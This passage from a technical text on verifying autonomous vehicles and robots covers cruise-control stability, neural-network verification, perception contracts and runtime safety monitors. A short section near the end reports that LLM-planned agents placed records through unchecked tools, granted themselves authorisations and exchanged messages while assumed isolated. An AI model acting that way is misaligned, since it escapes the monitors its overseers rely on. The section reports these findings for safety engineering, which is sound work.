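where s is the gap, v the car's speed, u the speed of the car in front, η the gap at standstill and h the time gap the system tries to keep. The constants k₁ and k₂ describe how strongly it reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. For a disturbance that oscillates with frequency ω, the square of the amplification factor is

(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁h)²ω²)

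This is at most 1 at every frequency exactly when

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

A longer time gap therefore makes a platoon more stable, but fewer cars fit on the road. Across all the cars and settings, k₁ was at most 0.064, k₂ at most 0.293 and h at most 2.2 seconds. Even a car with all three maximum values would reach only 1.6 on the left-hand side, and a delay makes the condition harder to meet. Gunter and colleagues' own analysis, which included the delay, also found every car string-unstable at both its shortest and its longest following distance.

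They confirmed the result for one model with a platoon of eight vehicles. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each follower braked harder than the one before. The last car fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switches off, and the driver had to take over. The leader's 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph by the seventh follower, an average increase of about 23% per car.

The simulation underestimated how much the last car would slow down. In the fitted model, its speed fell to just under 14 m/s, but the real car fell below 11.2 m/s. These speeds correspond to average factors of about 1.18 and 1.23 per car, so an error of roughly 4% per car was enough for the simulation to miss the point at which the driver had to take over. In four cases, simulations of the other cars at their shortest following distance produced collisions by the seventh or eighth vehicle, but these simulations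 left out the emergency braking that real cars have.

The cars are eight years old, and newer systems may behave differently. Gunter and colleagues also caution that cruise control may still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do.

### A proof for any number of cars

Braking that grows stronger from car to car causes jams, as on the ring track in Japan, but no collisions if every car keeps enough distance to stop. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proves that keeping this distance prevents collisions for any number of cars on a highway with any number of lanes.

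Let b be the weakest and B the strongest full braking of any car. A follower with position x and speed v is safely behind a leader with position y and speed w if

x + v²/(2b) < y + w²/(2B)

The left-hand side is where the follower stops if its brakes are the weakest allowed, and the right-hand side is where the leader stops if its brakes are the strongest. A car may take up to ε seconds to react, during which it may still be accelerating at the maximum rate A. The controller may therefore choose its acceleration freely only if the inequality still holds after adding

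(A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

to the left-hand side. Otherwise the car has to brake, or stay where it is if it has already stopped.

For example, if both cars travel at 30 m/s, with A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², and ε = 0.5 seconds, the follower must brake unless the gap is more than 39 metres. If every car were known to brake at exactly 8 m/s², 19 metres would be enough, so about half of the gap is needed only because the strength of the brakes is uncertain.

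Loos and colleagues proved with a theorem prover that two cars under this rule never collide. The step to any number of cars is short, because the relation passes along the line. If a third car at position z with speed q is in front of the leader, and the leader is safely behind it, then

x + v²/(2b) < y + w²/(2B) ≤ y + w²/(2b) < z + q²/(2B)

The middle step holds because b is at most B. The first car is therefore also safely behind the third and, by the same reasoning, behind every car ahead of it. As with contracts, local conditions imply the global property, and the argument holds for any number of cars.

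Once cars can change lanes, one car can receive conflicting requests from two others. A car merging in front of it may ask it to slow down while a car merging behind it asks it to speed up. Each manoeuvre is reasonable on its own, but the car in the middle can't comply with both requests. In the proof, a car may enter a lane only if it is already safely behind the car in front and the car behind is safely behind it, so no car's safety depends on another complying with such a request.

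The theorem covers collisions but not string stability, and each property needs its own proof. The controller is allowed to brake harder than the car in front, so a platoon can obey the rule and still produce a phantom jam. A string-stable platoon could still crash if the first car brakes harder than the followers can.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The cars in the proof don't need identical brakes, but they all have to follow the same safety rule. A human driver who cuts in too closely violates an assumption of the theorem. The proof also assumes that each car receives accurate information about the car in front within ε seconds, that every change of acceleration takes effect at once, and that the lanes are straight. Loos and colleagues list sensor errors, curved lanes and unsynchronised clocks and sensors as future work.

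If a lost message means an update takes 1 second instead of 0.5, the required gap in the example rises from 39 to 60 metres, and a car that relied on 39 no longer has a guarantee. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by combining the verified controller with a model of wireless communication. The controller allows a fixed time for each update. A longer allowance makes the update more likely to arrive in time but reduces how strongly the car can safely accelerate, so engineers have to trade reliability against traffic flow.

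*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) drops two of the assumptions in Dixon and colleagues' successful check. Its robots don't have to move at the same time, and they move in unbounded space instead of on a small grid. It gives a procedure for proving that the robots eventually form a chosen pattern from any starting arrangement, without colliding or separating. The robots' states and actions are still discrete. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* argues that some swarm properties require a model with both continuous motion and discrete decisions, like the one used in the highway proof.

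Another way to avoid tracking every robot is to describe the whole swarm statistically. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* warns that such an analysis is only as accurate as its statistical approximation. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) uses simulation data to set up its formal models, which makes the approximation less arbitrary. But these models also contain the simulator's errors, and a model checker's answers are exact only for the model, so engineers still have to measure the sim-to-real gap.

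## Learned components that have no specification

In the braking example, every component had a checkable guarantee. Many autonomous systems instead estimate distance with a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that engineers set by training it on labelled examples. Engineers can still write a guarantee for such a component, for instance that its estimate is within 1 metre of the true distance when an obstacle is in view. But they can't prove it, because the proof would have to cover every image the camera might take of an obstacle, and nobody can specify which images those are.

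A colour image of 360 × 200 pixels is a list of 216,000 numbers. Nobody has a formula for deciding whether such a list shows a pedestrian, because it would have to account for coats, umbrellas, wheelchairs, dusk and dirt on the lens. Such a formula could replace the network. Hsieh, Li and colleagues expected full formal verification of perception to remain difficult for the foreseeable future in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives the lack of specifications as the reason systems with learned perception are hard to analyse.

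### What can be proved about a network

Verification tools prove statements about a network's inputs and outputs as numbers. The most common is local robustness. For a network f, an image x and a small number ε, it says that

for every image x′ whose pixel values all differ from those of x by at most ε, f(x′) = f(x)

where f(x) is the class that the network assigns, such as "pedestrian". Another is a bound on the output, which says that f(x) stays between two limits for every x in some region. If the inputs are a few physical quantities, as in networks for aircraft collision avoidance, such a bound can be a real safety requirement. If they are pixels, the region usually contains only near-copies of one picture.

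The tools calculate how large the output can become. Take a tiny network with inputs a and b between 0 and 1 and the output

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each term lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If a ≥ b, the second term is zero and y is at most 1. If a < b, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1, so the property holds. Large networks are difficult to verify because k splits can produce 2ᵏ cases.

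Robustness is useful but far from sufficient for a vehicle. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. A pedestrian who takes one step to the side changes many pixels by much more than ε, so a proof about the image before the step does not cover the image after it.

### How far the tools reach

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A typical task consists of a network, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. The time limits for one set of tasks may total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines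 calculated bounds with splitting, as in the example above, but its bounds are tighter and it runs on a graphics processor.

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from the collision avoidance networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to the image classifier VGG-16, with about 138 million. VGG-16's inclusion does not mean that the tools can prove much about a network that large. Still, size is no longer the main obstacle for perception. Even if a tool could handle any network, someone would still have to specify the property to prove.

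Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In 2026 the organisers introduced a separate category for counterexamples in which the network's output violates the property only if one allows an error of up to 10⁻⁴. Such a counterexample earns full points but does not count as refuting another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a particular machine runs the network. An engineer can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stronger property than the system needs.

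### Perception contracts

Although nobody can define the right images, engineers can work out how wrong an estimate may be before it does harm. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, do this in three steps:

1. They assume that perception is perfect and prove the system safe with an invariant, a condition that every step preserves.
2. They look for pairs (g, ĝ) of a true value and an estimate such that the controller still preserves the invariant if it acts on ĝ while the truth is g. A perception contract is a set of such pairs.
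3. They run the network on images for which they know g and check that its estimates fall within the contract.

Suppose a car is y metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and at each step its controller moves it left by half the estimated distance ŷ. The invariant is that the car stays within 1 metre of the centre, so every step requires

|y − ŷ/2| ≤ 1

In the centre, where y = 0, any estimate from −2 to 2 metres is harmless. At y = 1, the estimate must be between 0 and 4 metres, so the network may overestimate the distance by 3 metres but underestimate it by only 1. An estimate below 0 would place the car on the wrong side of the centre and cause it to move further out. A contract that allowed the same error in both directions everywhere would have to limit it to 1 metre.

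Real contracts are more complicated, so Astorga and colleagues use a program to find them. A learning algorithm generates a contract that includes the harmless pairs from the images. A solver then searches the contract for a pair that would break the invariant, and the algorithm uses any pair it finds to correct the contract. They tried this on a simulated electric car in a 4-metre lane and on a farm robot that drives between rows of maize.

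Their first invariant for the car required that its combined error in position and heading never grow. With perfect perception the car satisfied this, but with a camera it violated the invariant even near the centre, where a tiny error can put the car on the wrong side. Since this does no harm, they relaxed the invariant for small deviations. When the car was near the edge and pointed outwards, however, the network often misjudged the lane and the controller drove off the road. Sometimes the solver returned only counterexamples that turned out to be false alarms. The researchers then accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

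The third step is still a test, and its result holds only for the conditions in the images. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore search for the conditions as well. They study an aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2,300 metres out. If they can't prove a landing safe across a range of lighting conditions, their algorithm narrows the range until it finds either a provable contract or a counterexample. It can identify a low sun, for example, as dangerous.

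They measure the share of estimates that fall within the contract. To know this share to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. At 95% confidence, that is about 15,000 samples for a margin of one percentage point and 1.5 million for a tenth of a point. But the proof requires every estimate during a landing to fall within the contract. If 99.9% do and a landing uses 1,000 estimates, one per landing falls outside on average. That need not cause an accident, because the contract is stricter than necessary, but the proof no longer applies to that landing.

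A controller in operation has no access to the true value, so it can't check whether the contract holds. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, address this by learning the reverse relation, which maps an estimate to a set that contains the true value with high probability. The controller can then allow for every value in the set.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

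Another approach is to measure how often the network is wrong and calculate how those errors affect the whole system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

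They divided position into five bands and heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. It chose the right band for position in 62.39% of them and for heading in 69.99%. In the model of the system, they replaced the camera and network with a table of these results. For example, when the aircraft points straight ahead, the model estimates "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. They then analysed this table together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, using a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state. Analysing up to 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds, because the size of the table does not depend on the size of the network.

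The published model is small enough to follow by hand for two steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.27, a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right, leaving the aircraft right of the line and pointing right. The controller should then turn the aircraft back, but with probability 0.037 the next estimate makes it turn right again, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. This second error usually happens because the network estimates that the aircraft is on the line and pointing left. The probability of breaking the limit within two moves is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

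The 1% is not an estimate for a real aircraft, because every turn in this coarse model changes the heading by a whole band, but the model does show which errors matter. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network makes no blatant errors about which side of the line the aircraft is on, and their data contain only eight such errors. However, the network classified 211 (10.7%) of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft pointed right as pointing left, and these errors cause most of the 1%.

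An added run-time guard checks the values inside the network and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. The network was right about position in 65.78% of the images that passed and about heading in 76%. In the two-step calculation, the guard lowers the probability of breaking the limit from 1% to about 0.4%.

The error rates were estimated from a sample, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the result. This calculation was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

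### The weakest assumption that keeps the system safe

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied the same taxiing system without using the network at all. Let M be the controller and the aircraft, P the safety property and ⊨ "satisfies". They calculate an assumption A such that, for every possible perception component N,

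N ⊨ A if and only if M‖N ⊨ P

This assumption is called the weakest because it permits every safe sequence of estimates. The analysis first lets the estimates in the model take any value, however wrong, and marks every run that breaks a limit. It then works backwards from each of these runs to the last estimate that could have prevented the violation, and prohibits the estimates that lead to it. The assumption consists of the sequences that remain.

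The assumption also yields a requirement for single images. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. With three bands each for position and heading, the network can give nine estimates. The three acceptable ones all make the controller turn left. The network is therefore allowed to be wrong about the position or the heading, as long as the error does not change the turn. This is much easier to satisfy than a requirement that both estimates be correct, and Boeing, the industry partner, used such requirements to draw up specifications for the network.

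TaxiNet does not come close to satisfying this one. The error rates in the paper's appendix imply that its estimate would be one of the three in only about 74% of cases. In the other 26%, the modelled aircraft would break a limit on its next move.

The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that a network satisfies the assumption, so they propose monitoring the assumption while the system runs. The aircraft knows only its estimates at that point, so they calculated a stricter version of the assumption that uses only those estimates. This version had 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 position bands, it had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model, and took 82 seconds to compute. However, the probability that the network eventually violates the stricter assumption approached 1 for both versions of the network they examined, although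 more slowly for the more accurate one. An aircraft that stopped at every violation would be safe in the model but would stop often.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and takes ten frames per second. At 15 metres per second, a car that misses the pedestrian in ten consecutive frames travels 15 metres without reacting. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. But if the cause is a dark coat against a dark wall, it will still be there in the next frame. If r is the probability that one miss is followed by another, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × r⁹.

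| r | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 0.9% |

As r approaches 100%, the result approaches 1%. The network then misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, instead of missing every pedestrian in about one frame in a hundred. A test on separate images can't distinguish these cases, because the miss rate is 1% in both. Engineers need recordings of whole encounters, and each encounter counts as only one of the 29,956 clean runs required for a limit of one in 10,000.

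In the taxiing study, Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume independently drawn images and a fixed distribution of inputs, and they leave relaxing these assumptions to future research. Their model draws a new estimate at every step, so an error at one step does not make an error at the next more likely. It also treats errors in position and heading as independent. In the second step of the calculation above, the network has to estimate that the aircraft is on the line (probability 0.339) and pointing left (0.107). The probability of both is 3.6% if the errors are independent, but could be as high as 10.7% if glare causes both.

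The run-time guard has the same weakness. In the model, the system takes another picture when an image fails the check and aborts after ten failures in a row. Since 17.9% of images fail, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, if failures are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the low probability of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well. But if a low sun caused the first failure, a picture taken a moment later will probably fail too.

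A second sensor, like the separately written programs that vote on an answer, helps only as far as its failures have different causes.

### End-to-end models

Some driving systems use a single network that turns camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Such an end-to-end model passes no distance estimate from perception to control. In the braking example, engineers could prove that the braking program commands full braking when the measured distance falls to 18 metres, and only had to test the sensor. When one network replaces both, the requirement becomes "brake fully for every image of an obstacle 18 metres away". This again refers to an undefined set of images, so engineers can no longer prove that the braking command is correct and have to test it too.

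The workarounds still partly apply to the network's commands. Engineers could measure how often it commands a left turn, a right turn or straight travel at each true position of the aircraft, and model-check the result. They could also calculate which commands are safe in each position. The contracts for the brakes and the bus remain valid. However, it is harder to decide whether an output is wrong, because many different paths through traffic may be acceptable, whereas testers can measure a pedestrian's true distance. It is also harder to find out why an output was wrong, since the network may have missed the pedestrian, or detected the pedestrian and planned badly.

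Developers can train an end-to-end model to output a list of the objects it detects as well as a planned path. The list helps them find faults, but a correct list is weak evidence about the path, because the path need not depend on it. They could restore the interface between detection and planning by having a separate program plan the path from the list alone, but the system would no longer be end-to-end.

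### What retraining invalidates

Engineers often retrain networks, for example to correct a mistake or add data from a new city. Vin and colleagues point out that even a small change of this kind can invalidate all earlier analysis of a system if engineers treat the system as a single unit. If they analyse it component by component, they have to repeat only the work that depends on the changed component.

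| Evidence | After retraining the network | After changing the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of local robustness | Repeat | Still valid |
| Measured error rates | Repeat | Valid if the images still represent the situations the system gets into |
| Proof that a perception contract keeps the system safe | Still valid | Repeat |
| Test that the network meets the contract | Repeat | Repeat if the contract changes |
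| Weakest assumption | Still valid | Repeat |
| Clean runs of the whole system | Repeat | Repeat |

The run-time guard for TaxiNet also has to be rebuilt after retraining, because its rules refer to individual values inside the old network. Changing the driving behaviour of an end-to-end model usually means retraining the whole network, so proofs about the controller cannot be carried over.

Engineers can keep the old test images, which saves much of the work of repeating the tests. But if they retrain the network until it passes on those images, the images no longer provide independent evidence, and the pass rate will probably be too high. They therefore need to keep some images that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions. The measured error rates can also become invalid without any retraining, because a new camera, a different airport or a season with lower sun can change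 the images the network receives.

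## Monitoring and overriding the system while it runs

Retraining a neural network invalidates its earlier tests, so engineers would like a safety proof that holds whatever the network does. Runtime assurance can provide one. A monitor watches the system while it runs and hands control to a simpler, verified backup when the system nears a safety limit, so the proof only has to cover the monitor and the backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers need not repeat this proof when they change the main controller, though they still need some confidence in that controller.

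### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network or even a human pilot, runs the system in normal operation, and a monitor can switch control to a verified backup. The backup can be crude, such as a program that only brakes.

The monitor has to act before the limit is broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but inevitably will. If C is the set of states that satisfy the limit now, the states from which the backup can still recover are

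S = {x ∈ C : if the backup takes over at x, the system never leaves C}

The switching rule leaves the untrusted controller in charge only if every state the system could reach before the next check is also in S. A system that starts in S then never breaks the limit, because the backup always takes over in time.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards an obstacle, its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. As in the earlier braking example, the car needs 10 metres to stop once the brakes engage, and it covers another metre before the next check. The monitor must therefore start the brakes whenever less than 11 metres remain. If it finds 10.9 metres and waits, only 9.9 metres remain at the next check, and the car can no longer stop in time.

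The 11-metre threshold is enough only if the car doesn't speed up between checks, but an untrusted controller might make it do so. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², it may cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s before the next check. It then needs 10.4 metres to stop, so the threshold rises to about 11.4 metres.

S is a simple formula for this car, but engineers may be unable to calculate it in advance for a complex system. The monitor then simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state at every check instead. The simulation can end once it reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup manoeuvre might end with it flying in a safe circle. This kind of monitor has its own sim-to-real gap, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to errors as the manoeuvre gets longer.

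Engineers also have to decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth and wear out the machinery. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a human operator having assessed the problem.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the sudden switch with a gradual correction. In the version that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present, a function h of the system's state is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The system stays safe if its commands always satisfy

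dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows h to fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge itself. If α(h) = γh, for example, h can't fall faster than h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. At each moment, a filter selects the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the untrusted controller's command.

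For the car, let s be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the strongest braking and a the acceleration. A suitable function is h = s − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left after a full stop. Its rate of change is −v − va/b, so the inequality becomes

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With b = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the filter imposes these limits on a car travelling at 10 m/s:

| Distance to the obstacle (m) | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
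|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |

The filter starts slowing the car gently at 20 metres, while the Simplex monitor brakes fully at about 11. A larger γ would make the filter act later and more abruptly. The brakes can always satisfy this inequality because full braking keeps h constant, but with a badly chosen h, the filter might require more braking than the car has. A filter that runs on a computer also needs a margin for the time between updates, like the extra metre in the Simplex example.

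Ames and colleagues also show that if noise pushes the system out of the safe set, commands that satisfy the inequality bring it back. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a later application of the method to an F-16 fighter jet.

### Monitoring assumptions as well as outcomes

Both methods rely on assumptions about the backup. On a wet road, the car's brakes might slow it at only 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the monitor applies the brakes at 11 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. A monitor that checks only distance can't detect the problem before braking starts. One that also estimates the road's grip can raise the threshold to 13.5 metres beforehand.

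The monitor's own inputs need checking too. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that each component still sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and that incoming values are reasonable. One of their examples is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls up. If the navigation data were wrong, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

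That is sensible in an aircraft with a pilot, who can still fly it. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so its designers may prefer to stop the taxi when an assumption fails. Each false alarm then stops a taxi unnecessarily. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks per second and one check in a million gives a false alarm. A single taxi would have a false alarm about once every 28 hours of driving, but a fleet of 800 would have one about every two minutes. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor more likely to miss a real danger.

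### Certificates that systems exchange when they connect

Engineers can check contracts between components in advance only if they know which components will work together. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) explains that traditional safety methods require a complete understanding of the system and its surroundings, which nobody has for systems that connect to others after deployment. Some of the checking therefore has to happen at run time.

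Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates for this purpose. In *WAP* (2021), they and their colleagues explain the certificates using a tractor and a baler, which gathers cut hay into bales and can control the tractor's speed and steering. Products on the market worked only for particular tractor-baler pairs that their manufacturers had analysed together, because there were too many combinations to analyse them all.

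Safety experts issue each machine's certificate during development, after checking the argument behind it. The certificate lists several levels of guarantee, each with its own logical condition. The condition combines demands on other machines with runtime evidence, such as a temperature or a position. When the machines connect, those that make no demands on others evaluate their certificates first. Their guarantees then satisfy the demands of the next machines, and this continues up to the baler's application.

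Suppose the danger is that the tractor starts moving by itself near a bystander. Near houses, the baler requires a strict guarantee from the tractor that this won't happen. In a remote field, where fewer people are exposed, a weaker guarantee is enough if reliable position data confirm the location. If neither requirement is met, the baler switches to a limited mode without automated steering.

Schneider and colleagues include runtime evidence partly because safe components do not necessarily form a safe whole. A fleet could use such evidence to limit its own size. In the earlier taxi example, the control centre could guarantee prompt answers in a power cut only if no more than 400 taxis are connected. The 401st taxi would then have to stay parked or use routes on which it needs no help. This works only if somebody thought to include the number of taxis in the certificate. *Model Based System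 Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) goes further and argues for letting systems evaluate complete safety arguments at run time.

### Synergistic Simplex

A backup that stops the car at every uncertainty can make it safe but useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to reduce this problem. A neural network drives the car, and a separate safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a simple geometric algorithm. The algorithm provably detects every obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. The designers use this guarantee to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time.

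In Perception Simplex, the safety layer stops the car when the network has missed a critical obstacle, but it can't distinguish an obstacle in the car's lane from one beside it. Its successor, Synergistic Simplex, lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection, so it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. The safety layer can also report a missed obstacle to the planner and request a new plan, and it brakes if the new plan fails verification.

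Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in simulation, running each combination of design and scenario ten times. To imitate a network that misses an obstacle, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
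| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The driving network could not accept requests for a new plan, so these were tested in a different simulator with a different planner. The vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment combined both kinds of communication.

Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision probability of up to 26%, so the safety claim rests mainly on the proof. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that the sensors work and that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. That is true, but even with this fault Perception Simplex would brake for a missed obstacle straight ahead, while the new safety layer might place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle.

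They count lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both functions belong to one network and use the same sensors, so they may fail together, for example when the sun is low. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an accident directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes one if the safety layer fails, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both functions fail, the accident probability is f₁ in Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ in Synergistic Simplex. If f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 1 and f₃ = 0.5, it rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Whether the new design is safer overall than one that stops too often depends on how often the two functions fail together, which the experiments didn't measure.

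### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a verified safety program to a small wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software that connects a robot's programs. The safety program's only rule is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

Using a model checker, they proved that whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved that, in a model of the program that relays speed commands, a stop request replaces every command with zero speed. In simulation, the safety program still had to stop the robot several times after they adjusted the navigation software. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time.

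The tests are reassuring, but the proofs cover little of the physical robot. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and the safety program records a stop as soon as it sends the command, so the first proof would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The rule also depends on distance but not speed. If the robot checked every 0.1 seconds and braked at 1 m/s², it could stop within 5 centimetres only from speeds up to about 0.23 m/s. The safety program also shares the laser scanner and the computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both programs.

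Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and plan to separate the two systems. They note that a robot can stop in a dangerous place and that the "absence of global or compositional guarantees" limits what they can claim about the whole system's safety. Their proofs do not show that two such robots, or two such safety programs in one robot, would be safe together.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

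Software agents need monitors too. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a language model plans medical evacuations by calling software tools. Steps that are each allowed may together amount to a violation. For example, an aircraft receives a protective medical marking, someone adds ammunition to its cargo list, and it then crosses the front line. The paper's monitor keeps a record of earlier steps and tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it.

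In 400 simulated missions with a simple scripted planner, the monitor reduced the share of missions with violations from 77.0% to zero. The share that delivered the patient's record fell from 100% to 85.0%, because some missions had no permissible way to deliver it. A test with a small language model also had no violations under the monitor, but it included only 12 missions per condition.

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues found and repaired two faults: three tools could place a record somewhere without the relevant check, and their agent could grant itself an authorisation it was supposed to obtain from someone else. Agents can also communicate through unknown pathways. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents assumed to be isolated had been exchanging messages.

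### Safeguards that conflict

Two overrides that are each correct on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose a lorry is close behind the car from the Simplex example, and a second safeguard limits the car's braking to 3 m/s² so that the lorry doesn't hit it. The obstacle monitor still triggers braking only when the obstacle is 11 metres away, because it is designed for braking at 5 m/s². If the limit takes priority, the car hits the obstacle at about 5.8 m/s. If the obstacle monitor takes priority, the lorry may hit the car.

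A filter based on control barrier functions has the same problem. One inequality might require an acceleration of at most −5 m/s² and the other at least −3 m/s², so no command would satisfy both. Engineers can avoid this by designing one backup for both limits. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 16.7 metres, so the joint monitor has to start braking when less than 17.7 metres remain. The set of states from which the car can satisfy both limits is smaller than the set from which it can satisfy either one alone, so the system has to act earlier.

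Sometimes engineers can instead specify when an override must not act. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions", an order that Hobbs and colleagues consider critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Specifying exceptions is practical for one aircraft, but the number of pairs to examine grows as n(n − 1)/2 for n overrides, so ten overrides have 45 pairs. Three overrides may also conflict even when every pair is compatible.

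### Robots that stop each other

A safeguard can also keep robots safe but prevent them from ever finishing their task. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites a 2020 result that filters based on control barrier functions can introduce undesirable stable equilibria, states in which the system settles without reaching its goal.

Suppose a robot's goal is behind the middle of a long wall, and its controller always steers straight towards the goal. The filter removes the part of each command that would drive the robot into the wall. The remaining part moves the robot sideways until it is directly opposite the goal, where it stops permanently.

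Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can block each other in the same way. Let h be the distance between them minus the required separation, and suppose each robot's filter limits its approach speed to γh/2. Then h shrinks at a rate of at most γh and never reaches zero, so the robots never collide. They also never pass each other, because both slow down as they get closer and neither reverses. A collision monitor does not detect this deadlock, and a proof that the robots never collide remains valid.

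A priority rule can resolve this, for instance by making the robot with the lower number reverse into a side passage. The rule needs its own proof, because a third robot may be waiting behind the one that has to reverse. Engineers can also have a monitor report any robot that hasn't moved for a minute, but somebody still has to provide a manoeuvre that frees it.

### When hundreds of vehicles stop

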